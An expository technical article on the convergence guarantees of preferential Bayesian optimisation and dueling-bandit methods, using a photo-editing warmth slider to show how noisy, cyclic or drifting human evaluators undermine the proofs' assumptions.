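# Convergence of preference-based optimisation when human evaluators are noisy, inconsistent and drifting

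## How optimisation from human comparisons works

Preference-based optimisation searches for the option a person likes best when the person can compare options but cannot write down what makes one good. A program shows two or more options, the person picks one, and the program uses the pick to decide what to show next. Designers have applied the method to fonts, colours and computer animation. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to image generators, and *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) names the wording of prompts for language models as another use.

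The *evaluator* is the person or group whose judgements the program receives. Researchers have proved that several of these programs converge, which roughly means that they settle on the best option as answers accumulate. The proofs assume that the evaluator has a single, fixed set of preferences and makes errors that follow a known probability distribution. Real evaluators also contradict themselves and change their minds, and how much of the convergence guarantee still holds depends on which of these occurs.

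### The loop

Adjusting a photograph involves 10 to 15 common settings, such as exposure, saturation and sharpness, according to *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025). Ten sliders with ten positions each give ten billion combinations, and nobody has a formula for "looks right" that a computer could maximise. For simplicity, suppose a photo-editing app has a single slider for warmth, running from 0 (bluish) to 1 (orange).

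1. The app shows the photograph at warmth 0.2 and at warmth 0.8, side by side.
2. The person picks 0.8.
3. The app updates its model of how much the person likes each position of the slider. The estimate rises around 0.8, falls around 0.2 and stays vague in between.
4. An *acquisition function*, a formula that scores how useful it would be to ask about each setting, selects the next pair. Often the app keeps the current favourite, 0.8, and sets a challenger against it, say 0.6.

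The app repeats these steps until the person is satisfied or bored, then returns the setting with the highest estimate.

Step 4 strongly affects how many rounds a search takes. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) had five people search for a target among computer images of 38 materials. In each round, people picked whichever of two images looked more like the target. One image was always the current favourite. When the program chose the other at random, people needed 18.4 rounds on average over 50 trials. Choosing the image for which the model's prediction was least certain barely helped (17.9 rounds). Choosing the one with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it might beat the favourite, reduced the average to 8.6. However, people could see the target throughout, so their aim could hardly change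 during the search, as it can in most real searches.

If two settings are equally good, the choice between them is a coin toss, however many times the question is repeated. A program that looks for the least predictable answer could therefore ask about that pair forever. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by looking for pairs where the *probability* of each answer is uncertain, since that uncertainty shrinks with data.

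Brochu and colleagues argue for comparisons over numerical ratings on the grounds that people judge differences better than absolute magnitudes, and that their use of a rating scale shifts over time. Li and colleagues call ratings the less efficient format, but Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, say that preferences take more questions. The two claims mostly concern different interfaces. Li and colleagues are referring to a gallery, where a single pick ranks one option above several others, whereas a choice between two images yields a single yes or no.

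### From utility to the probability of a choice

The model in step 3 needs a bridge between taste and clicks. Theorists assume that each option x has a *latent utility* f(x), an unobserved number for how good x is to the evaluator. A *link function* μ turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

$$P(x \succ x') = \mu\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)$$

Here x ≻ x′ means that the evaluator picks x over x′. The link function μ rises with the difference in utility, and μ(0) = 1/2, so the evaluator is equally likely to pick either of two equally good options. The usual choice is the logistic sigmoid, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the *Bradley-Terry model* (also Bradley-Terry-Luce). If one version of the photograph has a utility 1 higher than another, the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under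 this model, errors are common when two options are close in utility and rare when they are far apart.

When an evaluator picks from a gallery, the probability of picking option i is e^(f(i)) divided by the sum of e^(f(j)) over all options j on screen. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing. The unit of utility is also arbitrary. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related model in which random noise perturbs the utilities before the person compares them. Doubling both the utilities and the noise does not change any choice probability. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a person who has strong preferences and answers carelessly from one who has weak preferences and answers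 carefully.

Updating the model means asking which utility functions would have made the recorded answers likely. In Bayesian form, with r the winner and c the loser of each of M comparisons,

$$P(f \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; P(f)\,\prod_{i=1}^{M} P\big(r_i \succ c_i \mid f\big)$$

The first factor, the prior, describes which functions were plausible before anyone answered. The product over the answers contains three assumptions about the evaluator. Every term uses the same f, which assumes that the evaluator's preferences don't change. Every term also uses the same link function to convert differences in f into probabilities, which assumes that the distribution of errors is known and constant. Multiplying the terms assumes that errors are independent of one another.

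### Finite sets and continuous sets

Two families of methods use this kind of feedback. A *dueling bandit* is a problem in which the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the standard version, which has K options and a fixed win probability for each pair. The learner estimates each probability by the share of wins and puts a confidence interval around it. Once the whole interval lies above one half, the learner can treat the winner as better and, in many algorithms, drop the loser. This can take many comparisons. Under Hoeffding's bound, at 95% confidence for a single check, 7 wins out of 10 give an interval of 0.70 ± 0.43, which still includes one half, while 70 out of 100 narrow it to 0.70 ± 0.14, which is enough to pick the winner.

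Such a learner does not need a utility function, but it does need a definition of "best". The usual one is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option with probability at least one half. (Many papers require strictly more than one half, which makes the winner unique.) Probabilities that come from a utility function always rank the options, so a Condorcet winner exists. *ANACONDA* (2022), a paper on dueling bandits with changing preferences, points out that many tables have a Condorcet winner but no overall ranking. An algorithm that assumes only a Condorcet winner can therefore tolerate inconsistent preferences among the other options.

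Pairwise tables stop being practical when there are many options. Ten options make 45 pairs, whereas the ten billion settings of the photo app make about 5 × 10^19. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* handles large or continuous sets by letting each answer count for similar options too. It does so through a *kernel*, a function that states how closely the utilities of two options should go together. A popular kernel for the warmth slider is

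$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

where θ sets how far an answer reaches. With θ = 0.2, the kernel between warmth 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.88, and between 0.5 and 0.9 it is 0.14. If the person turns out to like 0.5, the model raises its estimate at 0.6 almost as much and hardly moves the one at 0.9. A *Gaussian process*, the usual probabilistic model here, uses the kernel to give every setting a predicted utility and a margin of uncertainty, including settings that nobody has seen. González and colleagues found that their method needed far fewer comparisons than the alternatives they tried, and they credit the way it models these correlations. The saving rests on an assumption about taste, that similar settings please about equally, and a badly chosen θ can spoil it.

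The statistical models of comparison are much older than the optimisation loop that uses them. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person comparing two specimens has an inner reaction to each, and that the comparison reflects how these reactions differ on that occasion. If the reactions follow a bell curve, the resulting link function is very close in shape to the sigmoid. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the logistic version first appeared in Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chu and Ghahramani combined Thurstone's model with Gaussian processes in 2005. Brochu and colleagues first presented their "preference gallery", which put a person inside the search loop, in 2007. Yue and Joachims introduced dueling bandits in 2009, for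 a narrower setting than the name now covers, and in 2017 González and colleagues combined the two lines of work under the name preferential Bayesian optimisation.

### Regret and convergence

Regret measures how far a method falls short of the best option, x*. *Cumulative regret* adds up the shortfall of everything that the learner shows over T rounds, averaging over the two options in each pair:

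$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f(x^*) - \frac{f(x_t) + f(x'_t)}{2}\right]$$

A round that pairs the best option with one whose utility is 1 lower has a regret of 0.5. Some papers define regret with probabilities instead of utilities, which gives the same round a regret of (0.50 + 0.73 − 1)/2, or about 0.12. Kayal and colleagues note that the two definitions agree up to constants that depend on the link function.

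A round adds nothing to cumulative regret only if both options are as good as the best. With a single best option, a learner with low cumulative regret must therefore end up comparing that option with itself, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues observe that it then stops gathering information. Minimising cumulative regret makes sense for a music service, where every bad suggestion annoys a listener. In the photo app, nobody minds a few ugly previews, so the relevant measure is *simple regret*, the shortfall f(x*) − f(x̂) of the option x̂ that the program recommends at the end.

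Both measures assume that the best option does not change. *Dynamic regret* is cumulative regret measured against whichever option is best in each round. Suppose a person gives version A a utility of 1 and version B a utility of 0 for 50 rounds, and the reverse for the next 50. A program that shows only A throughout has a dynamic regret of 50. However, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) and much other work on changing preferences compare the learner with the best single option in hindsight. By that standard the same program has zero regret, because no fixed choice would have done better. A guarantee of low regret by this standard can therefore hold even when the program shows the person the worse version half the time.

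"Converges" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that cumulative regret, R(T), grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero. For example, if R(T) is the square root of T, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. It can also mean that simple regret approaches zero, so the final recommendation approaches the best option. If the average regret becomes small, at least some of the options shown must have been nearly optimal, but the program still has to work out which ones.

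Neither meaning limits the number of rounds, but real sessions are short. Li and colleagues say that earlier gallery methods needed 10 to 15 rounds. In their own image experiment, people took 9.5 rounds when the program started from nothing and 5.9 when it could draw on models of previous users with the same aim. Nobody can work out how good the picture will be after round 12 from a limit as T grows. The bounds and their conditions are covered with the guarantees for a well-behaved evaluator.

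### What can lie behind a reversed answer

Suppose the photo app has three versions of a picture: warm, neutral and cool. The person picks warm over neutral and neutral over cool, but then picks cool over warm.

Inconsistent answers could be *noise*, random variation around fixed preference probabilities. Suppose the utilities of warm, neutral and cool are 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this person picks cool over warm about 12% of the time, even without confusion or a change in preferences. Three independent answers, one for each pair, form a cycle (warm over neutral, neutral over cool, cool over warm, or the reverse) in about 13% of cases, so a cycle in the answers is weak evidence of a cycle in the preferences.

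*Inconsistency* means preference probabilities that no single utility function can produce. In the simplest case, a person picks warm over neutral, neutral over cool and cool over warm, each with probability 70%. A utility function would have to rank warm above itself, which is impossible, and no version is a Condorcet winner. In a milder case, warm beats neutral, neutral beats cool and warm beats cool, all with probability 73%. The order is clear and warm is best, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two probabilities imply that warm should beat cool with probability 88%. No other strictly increasing link function can make all three probabilities 73% either.

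*Preference drift* is change over time in what the evaluator prefers. The person's utilities for warm, neutral and cool start at 2, 1 and 0 and shift to 0, 1 and 2 over twenty rounds. The preferences are coherent at every moment, and the errors follow the usual law.

| Evaluator | Warm over neutral | Neutral over cool | Cool over warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but noisy | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Cyclic | 70% | 70% | 70% |
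| Drifting, before the change | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Drifting, after the change | 27% | 27% | 88% |

*Scale drift* is change over time in how the evaluator uses a rating scale while preferences stay the same. At first the person rates warm 8 out of 10, neutral 6 and cool 4. Later, after seeing many better pictures, the same person scores everything five points lower, so warm gets a 3. A program that compares this 3 with the earlier 4 for cool will record a preference for cool that the person never had. In a side-by-side choice, the stricter standard applies to both pictures and cancels out, which is a large part of the argument for using comparisons.

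So a single reversed entry fits all of these explanations, though not equally well. The pick of cool over warm is about seven times as likely after the change of taste as under plain noise. But if only one person in ten has changed by this point and the rest are just noisy, the chance that this person has changed is only about 45%.

Noise, cyclic preferences and changes of taste call for different responses. Asking the same question again averages out noise. If the evaluator's preferences are cyclic, more answers only strengthen the evidence for the cycle. If the evaluator's taste changes, the early answers become misleading. When the program pools equal numbers of answers from before and after the change, every pair in the example comes out at 50%, as if the person had never had a preference. Ou and colleagues observe that researchers often assume a reversed choice is noise without looking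 closely at the person who made it.

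## The guarantees for a well-behaved evaluator

A person using the photo app gives one yes-or-no answer per round. A convergence guarantee has to show that, under some assumptions about the person, so little feedback is enough to find the best of a huge number of settings. In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced POP-BO and proved what they describe as the first bound on cumulative regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation over continuous sets. In the same year, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause proved a tighter bound for MaxMinLCB in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, and in 2025 Kayal and colleagues improved on both with MR-LPF (Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback).

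### What the proofs assume

All three papers describe the evaluator in the same way.

1. The evaluator has one latent utility function f, which stays the same for the whole search.
2. The function f belongs to the function space of a known kernel k, and its norm in that space is at most some number B.
3. The evaluator picks x over x′ with probability μ(f(x) − f(x′)), and the program knows the link function μ. All three papers use the logistic sigmoid.
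4. Once a pair is on the screen, the answer depends on nothing else. Earlier answers, tiredness and the position of the pictures play no part.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) takes its kernel assumption from these same papers, so the description has become standard.

The second assumption needs some unpacking. A kernel's function space (its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*) contains the functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel, centred on different options. The norm measures how large and how wiggly such a function is. If the norm is at most B, then for any two options

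$$|f(x)-f(x')| \;\le\; B\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}$$

For the warmth slider with θ = 0.2 and B = 2, the utilities at warmth 0.5 and 0.6 can differ by at most 0.97, while those at 0.5 and 0.9 can differ by up to 2.63. This limit lets an answer about one setting count as evidence about its neighbours.

Kayal and colleagues call the assumption very general because the function spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded domain. But the proofs require f itself to be in the space. A person who likes every warmth up to 0.7 and hates everything above it has a utility function with a jump, and the slider's kernel space contains no such function. A smooth approximation would be in the space, but the steeper it is, the larger B must be. B is also unknown in advance, so Xu and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it whenever the recorded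 answers look too unlikely.

### Fitting a utility function to yes-or-no answers

Write h(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′) for the difference in utility, and let y = 1 if the evaluator picked x and y = 0 if they picked x′. The program estimates h by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[-y_i\log\mu\big(h(x_i,x'_i)\big)-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\mu(h(x_i,x'_i))\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$$

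The sum is the usual logistic regression loss, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the person's answers. The last term, the *regulariser*, penalises large norms, and λ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because answers are often unanimous. Suppose the person compares warmth 0.8 with warmth 0.2 ten times and picks 0.8 every time. Without the penalty, the fit keeps improving as the estimated difference grows, so the best estimate is infinite. With λ = 1, the estimate is about 2.1, which means picking 0.8 about 89% of the time.

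Since h takes a pair as its input, the model needs a kernel that compares pairs. Pásztor and colleagues derive one from the ordinary kernel and call it the *dueling kernel*. For the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) it is

$$k_D\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)=\big[k(a,c)-k(a,d)\big]-\big[k(b,c)-k(b,d)\big]$$

For the slider, the dueling kernel between "0.8 against 0.2" and "0.7 against 0.3" is 1.68, close to the 1.98 between the first comparison and itself. An answer to one is therefore strong evidence about the other. Reversing the second pair to "0.3 against 0.7" changes the value to −1.68. The kernel is zero if either comparison is between an option and itself.

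Pásztor and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the kernel, every function h in the new space is a difference f(x) − f(x′) for some f in the old one, and that h and f have the same norm. The condition fixes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. Learning from comparisons becomes ordinary logistic regression with an unusual kernel, so existing proofs apply. The model's estimated difference between warm and cool also always equals the difference between warm and neutral plus the difference between neutral and cool. The model therefore cannot represent a cycle, even if the evaluator's answers form one.

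### Confidence intervals

To discard an option safely, the program needs to know how wrong its estimate could be. The papers prove intervals of the form

$$\big|\mu(h_t(x,x'))-\mu(h(x,x'))\big|\;\le\;\beta\,\sigma_t(x,x')$$

where h_t is the estimate after t answers, σ_t is the model's uncertainty about the pair and β is a multiplier that makes the interval hold with high probability. The uncertainty is

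$$\sigma_t^2(z)=k_D(z,z)-k_t(z)^{\top}\big(K_t+\lambda\kappa I\big)^{-1}k_t(z)$$

Here z is a pair, K_t is the table of dueling-kernel values among the pairs already shown, k_t(z) lists the values between those pairs and z, and κ is a constant that depends on the link function. The answers y do not appear in this formula, so the uncertainty about a pair depends only on which pairs the person has seen.

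The multiplier β covers two sources of error. One is the penalty, which pulls every estimate towards zero by an amount that the norm bound B limits. The other is randomness in the answers. If the person picks x with probability 73%, the error y − μ(h) is 0.27 for 73% of answers and −0.73 for the other 27%, which averages to zero. Independent errors with zero mean largely cancel when the program adds up many of them, and standard inequalities bound what remains. A wrong link function would give the errors a nonzero mean, and collecting more answers would not make them cancel.

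How wide the interval must be depends on how the program picks its pairs. MaxMinLCB chooses each pair in the light of all earlier answers. A lucky run of answers then influences which questions follow, and the errors no longer behave like a sum with fixed weights. Pásztor and colleagues prove intervals that hold anyway, at the price of a β that grows with the square root of the information gain. Kayal and colleagues avoid that growth by selecting pairs using σ alone, which does not depend on the answers. Their multiplier is

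$$\beta=L\left(B+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

where L is the steepest slope of the link function (1/4 for the sigmoid) and δ is the probability that the interval fails.

One step in their proof of this formula looks incomplete. The weights on the errors also depend on the fitted function h_t, which depends on the answers, so fixing the pairs does not fix the weights. Kayal and colleagues bound the size of the weights but then treat the sum as if the weights were constants. The proof may be repairable, perhaps by requiring longer rounds, but until someone repairs it, the improvement of MR-LPF over MaxMinLCB is less certain than the theorem suggests.

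### Information gain

The remaining ingredient is how quickly σ shrinks. Its rate depends on the *information gain*

$$\Gamma(T)=\max_{T\text{ pairs}}\;\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\lambda^{-1}K_T\big)$$

which measures how much T comparisons could reveal about the function if the program chose them as well as possible. With λ = 1, showing "0.8 against 0.2" ten times gives a value of 1.52 for the expression inside the maximum. Ten more repeats add only 0.33. Ten comparisons between entirely unrelated options would give 5.49.

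*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) explains that information gain is connected to regret because it is closely related to the sum of the model's variances at the points it samples. In the notation used here, the sum of σ² over N comparisons is at most a constant times Γ(N). If the program always shows the most uncertain pair, no pair can be more uncertain at the end than the shown pairs were, on average, when they were shown. After N comparisons, σ is therefore at most of order √(Γ(N)/N) everywhere.

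How fast Γ grows depends on the kernel. In d dimensions, it grows like a power of log T for the slider's kernel (the squared exponential), and like T^(d/(2ν+d)) for the *Matérn* family, which allows rougher functions and where ν measures smoothness. Pásztor and colleagues show that the dueling kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice those of the ordinary kernel, so moving from single options to pairs does not change these rates. Xu and colleagues noted that another measure of complexity, the *eluder dimension* (roughly, how long a series of queries can keep producing surprises), was poorly understood for kernel spaces. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* has since bounded its own version of that measure in terms of information gain.

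### MR-LPF round by round

MR-LPF fixes the total number of comparisons, T, in advance and divides them into a few rounds. The first round has √T comparisons, and each later round has √(N × T), where N is the length of the previous round (all rounded up). With T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 comparisons, and a final round uses the remaining 112.

Each round goes as follows.

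1. The program starts with an empty record of answers and a list of options that could still be the best. In the first round this list contains every option.
2. It shows the pair on the list with the largest σ, updates σ and repeats until the round is full. The answers don't influence which pairs appear, so the program could print all 100 questions of the first round in advance.
3. At the end of the round it fits h to the answers from that round only.
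4. It keeps an option if, against every other option on the list, the top of the interval for its probability of winning is at least one half. It deletes the rest for good.

Suppose the fitted model gives warmth 0.2 a 30% chance of beating 0.8. If the margin is 15 percentage points, the top of the interval is 45% and the program deletes 0.2. If the margin is 25 points, 0.2 stays for another round.

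The best option survives as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. It beats every rival with probability at least one half, so the top of its interval never falls below one half. Any other option that survives a round must be close to the best, because its interval against the best option still reaches one half. Its true probability of beating the best option is therefore at most 2βσ below one half. For a round of N comparisons, this bound is of order √(Γ(T)/N), ignoring β.

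This explains the odd round lengths. The regret of a round is at most its length times the largest shortfall among the options that survived the previous round:

$$\sqrt{N_{r-1}T}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(T)}{N_{r-1}}}\;=\;\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$$

The length of the previous round cancels, so every round after the first contributes about the same amount. The first round has no earlier information, but each comparison adds at most 1/2 (in probability) to the regret, so 100 comparisons add at most 50. The number of rounds grows only like log log T (five for T = 10,000). The cumulative regret is therefore of order √(Γ(T)T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

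Kayal and colleagues also bound simple regret, showing that any option still on the list at the end is within order √(Γ(T)/T) of the best. Their proof relies on each round being longer than the one before, but in this example the last round has only 112 comparisons and the one before it has 5,625. The bound still holds, because every option left at the end also survived the longer round.

### The constant κ

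The slope of the sigmoid determines how much a comparison reveals. For two equally good options, a small change in utility has a clear effect on the choice probability. For a lopsided pair it has almost none. If one option is better by 9, the evaluator picks the worse one about once in 8,100 answers, and if it is better by 10, about once in 22,000. Only these rare upsets can tell the two cases apart. The constant κ describes the worst pair that the program might show:

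$$\kappa=\max_{x,x'}\frac{1}{\dot\mu\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)}$$

where μ̇ is the slope of the link function. If all options are equally good, κ is 4. If utilities run from −1 to 1 it is 9.5, and if they run from −5 to 5 it exceeds 22,028.

Because κ multiplies λ in the formula for σ, each answer reduces σ by less when κ is large. With λ = 1, halving the variance for "0.8 against 0.2" takes about 3 repeats if κ is 6 and about 11,000 if κ is 22,028. The multiplier β also grows with √κ. Pásztor and colleagues state their rate as Γ(T)√T, treating κ as a constant. The constants omitted from that rate multiply to order κ² when κ is large, with √κ from β and κ^(3/2) from the factor that turns uncertainty into regret. Kayal and colleagues therefore write the bound as Γ(T)κ²√T. With utilities from −5 to 5, κ² is about 485 million.

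MR-LPF removes lopsided pairs by deleting bad options. If the first round is long enough, each remaining option beats any other with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning, so for these pairs it is at least 3/16 and its inverse is at most 16/3. From the second round on, the proof can use 6 in place of κ, and κ disappears from the leading term of the bound.

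The theorem still depends on κ, because Kayal and colleagues' bound applies only when T is at least some T₀, which depends on κ and is large enough for the first round to work as intended. They give the condition that defines T₀ but no numbers. For 100 options, utilities from −5 to 5, λ = 1, B = 5 and 95% confidence, the condition requires more than 10^22 comparisons. With utilities from −1 to 1 and B = 1, it still requires over a billion. These figures come from worst-case inequalities, and MR-LPF may work well with far fewer comparisons, but the theorem provides no guarantee for any search with a human evaluator.

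The experiments do not use the theorem's intervals either. Kayal and colleagues set β to 1 for their synthetic functions. In a restaurant recommendation task built from Yelp reviews, they tried several values and found that 0.1 worked best for MR-LPF. The theorem would require a β above 9 for that task at 95% confidence, so the version that performed well deleted options far more readily than the proof allows.

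### How the competing methods compare

POP-BO always compares each new option with the one it introduced in the previous round. This saves effort when trying an option is slow, for example when office workers have to sit in a room at a new temperature before they can judge it. The program keeps every utility function whose likelihood is within a certain margin of the best fit's, and looks for the new option with the largest gain in utility over the previous one under any of these functions. The problem is the size of the margin, which grows roughly as √(Γ(T)T) in Xu and colleagues' proof. The regret bound is the square root of the product of this margin and Γ(T)T, which gives (Γ(T)T)^(3/4).

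MaxMinLCB treats the choice of a pair as a game between two players. For every candidate, a "follower" finds the opponent that minimises the candidate's guaranteed probability of winning (the bottom of the interval). A "leader" then picks the candidate whose guaranteed probability against that opponent is highest. If f were known, both players would pick the best option and the regret would be zero. The game approaches this outcome as the intervals narrow.

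Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, added a guarantee for a simpler method. *Thompson sampling* draws a random utility function from the model's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Their version makes two independent draws, finds the best option under each and shows the evaluator those two. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the program scores each option relative to a reference option. Lazzaro and colleagues prove that the choice of reference does not affect which option scores highest, whereas it can change the result for methods that use the top of an interval. "Finite time" means that the bound holds for a run of a given length, not only in the limit. The bound is β√(Γ(T)T), and β grows like √Γ(T), so the rate is Γ(T)√T.

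| Method | How it picks a pair | Order of cumulative regret | With Γ(T) = 10 and T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | Previous option against the most promising challenger | (Γ(T)T)^(3/4) | 5,623 |
| MaxMinLCB | Strongest candidate against its toughest opponent | Γ(T)κ²√T | 1,000 × κ² |
| Thompson sampling | Best options under two random draws | Γ(T)√T, with κ inside β | 1,000, before κ |
| MR-LPF | Most uncertain pair among the survivors | √(Γ(T)T), once T ≥ T₀ | 316 |

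The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows relative sizes and does not predict regret.

The differences matter most for rough functions with many inputs. Suppose the photo app has ten sliders and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. Then Γ(T) grows like T^(2/3). The bounds for MaxMinLCB and Thompson sampling grow like T^(7/6), which is faster than T, so they don't guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. The bound for POP-BO is even weaker. The bound for MR-LPF grows like T^(5/6), so its average regret shrinks to zero, but only as T^(−1/6). Cutting this bound on average regret to a tenth takes a million times as many comparisons, which is more than any person could make.

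A program with a better bound does not always perform better. Pásztor and colleagues used their own confidence intervals to test several pair-selection rules on eight problems, with 2,000 comparisons each. MultiSBM, which selects pairs in the same way as POP-BO, had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB on four problems, though some of the differences were small, and higher regret on the other four. POP-BO's weak bound therefore seems to come more from its wide confidence set than from the way it selects pairs.

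The evidence on MR-LPF conflicts. Kayal and colleagues found that it had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB on every function they tried. Lazzaro and colleagues compared the methods on the Ackley function, a standard test with many local peaks, and found that Thompson sampling had much lower cumulative regret than MR-LPF and about the same as MaxMinLCB. Run length may partly explain the difference, since the earlier paper used 2,000 comparisons on this function and the later one used 300. With T = 300, MR-LPF uses its first 92 comparisons for two rounds of exploration.

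### A short list of options

With K separate options and no kernel, the learner has to rule out each bad option through comparisons of its own. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives the minimum. Any learner whose regret grows slowly on every problem with a Condorcet winner needs about log T / d(p, 1/2) comparisons to establish that an option loses to some rival, where p is the option's probability of winning and

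$$d(p,\tfrac12)=\log 2+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With T = 10,000, ruling out an option that wins 30% of the time takes about 112 comparisons, while ruling out one that wins 45% takes about 1,840.

Good algorithms come close to this. For each losing option, the *gap* Δ is the amount by which the Condorcet winner's chance of beating it exceeds one half. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* gives a regret bound whose main term is the sum of (4 log T + 12)/Δ over the losing options, which is of order K log T when the gaps are fixed. Earlier bounds under the same assumption either grew with K² or depended on 1/Δ², which is 20 times as large as 1/Δ at a gap of 0.05. With ten options, nine of which lose to the best one 70% of the time, the main term is about 2,200 at T = 10,000 and 2,600 at T = 100,000, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by less than a fifth. However, a learner that never showed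 the best option would have a regret of only 2,000 after 10,000 comparisons, so here too the bound is useful only in long runs.

When the gaps are tiny, log T/Δ becomes very large, and a gap-independent bound of order √(KT) is better. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves both rates for a single algorithm that can show more than two options at once. With a fixed Condorcet winner, the algorithm's regret is of order log T/Δ, summed over the losing options. The √(KT) rate holds even if an adversary sets the preferences in each round, but regret is then measured against one fixed option.

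### Do comparisons need more answers than scores?

Suppose the evaluator could give each option a noisy numerical score. *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T \gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that, for every non-constant continuous kernel, any method has regret of at least order √(Γ(T)T/log T) on some functions. The best methods that use scores achieve regret of order √(Γ(T)T), so the best possible regret with scores is known up to a logarithmic factor.

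Xu and colleagues' bound for comparisons was worse than the standard bound for scores by a factor of about T^(1/4). They thought this reasonable, since a preference can be worked out from two scores but not the other way round. Kayal and colleagues' rate for comparisons matches the best rate for scores, which suggests that the extra factor came from Xu and colleagues' method of proof. Kayal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback need the same order of samples to find a nearly optimal option.

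That conclusion also needs a lower bound for comparisons. Kayal and colleagues argue that anyone with two noisy scores can produce a comparison by reporting which is higher. If the noise in each score follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the comparison follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A method that uses T comparisons therefore cannot beat the best method that uses 2T such scores. They present this argument as informal because the lower bound they use for scores assumes Gaussian noise. The gap looks technical, since proofs of this kind mainly need a small change in f to have a very small effect on the distribution of the feedback, roughly proportional to the square of the change, and this also holds for Gumbel noise and Bradley-Terry answers.

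Rates of "the same order" can still differ by a large constant factor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison reveals the sign of a noisy difference in utility. *Fisher information* measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. By this measure, the sign carries 75% as much information as the noisy difference itself when the two options are equally good, but only 14% when their utilities differ by 3. Comparisons are therefore nearly as informative as scores when options have similar utilities and much less informative otherwise, which is also why MR-LPF benefits from removing weak options early.

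With either kind of feedback, the number of answers needed can grow very quickly as the target error shrinks. A search with a Matérn kernel needs about 1/ε^(2+d/ν) comparisons to get within ε of the best option. With the ten sliders (d = 10) and ν = 2.5, the exponent is 6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many answers.

Lazzaro and colleagues studied the practical trade-off between scores and comparisons using data on 63 catalysts made from silver, gold and zinc, aiming to maximise hydrogen yield. With equal numbers of observations, Thompson sampling had much lower regret with scores than with comparisons. They then gave both versions the same budget and made a score cost 1, 3, 5 or 7 times as much as a comparison. Comparisons performed better when scores were expensive enough. The case for comparisons therefore depends on their being cheaper or more reliable than scores. The experiment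 could not show whether they are, because Lazzaro and colleagues generated the preferences from the recorded yields. Xu and colleagues likewise drew their answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so both experiments show how a program performs when the assumptions about the evaluator are true.

### Where each assumption enters the proof

MR-LPF's permanent deletions are safe only if the best option never changes. Suppose the program deletes warmth 0.3 at the end of the second round, after 1,100 comparisons, and the person comes to prefer 0.3 at comparison 2,000. The program never shows 0.3 again, so none of the remaining 8,000 answers can reveal the mistake. MaxMinLCB recalculates its list of plausible options from the full set after every answer, so a rejected option can return. But it fits one function to all the answers, so old answers continue to count against that option.

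The table follows the proof for MR-LPF.

| Assumption | Step of the proof that uses it |
|---|---|
| The utility function is fixed within a round | The program fits one function h to all of the round's answers |
| The best option is the same in every round | An option that is not the best now can never become the best, so deleting it is safe |
| Choice probabilities come from differences in a single utility function | The dueling kernel can represent the preferences, and the best option wins at least half the time against every rival |
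| The utility function has norm at most B under a known kernel | The pull of the regulariser has a limit, and σ describes the uncertainty about pairs that nobody has seen |
| The program knows the link function | The errors y − μ(h) have zero mean, and κ bounds how little a comparison can reveal |
| Answers are independent given the pair | The errors cancel as the program adds them up, which sets the random part of β |
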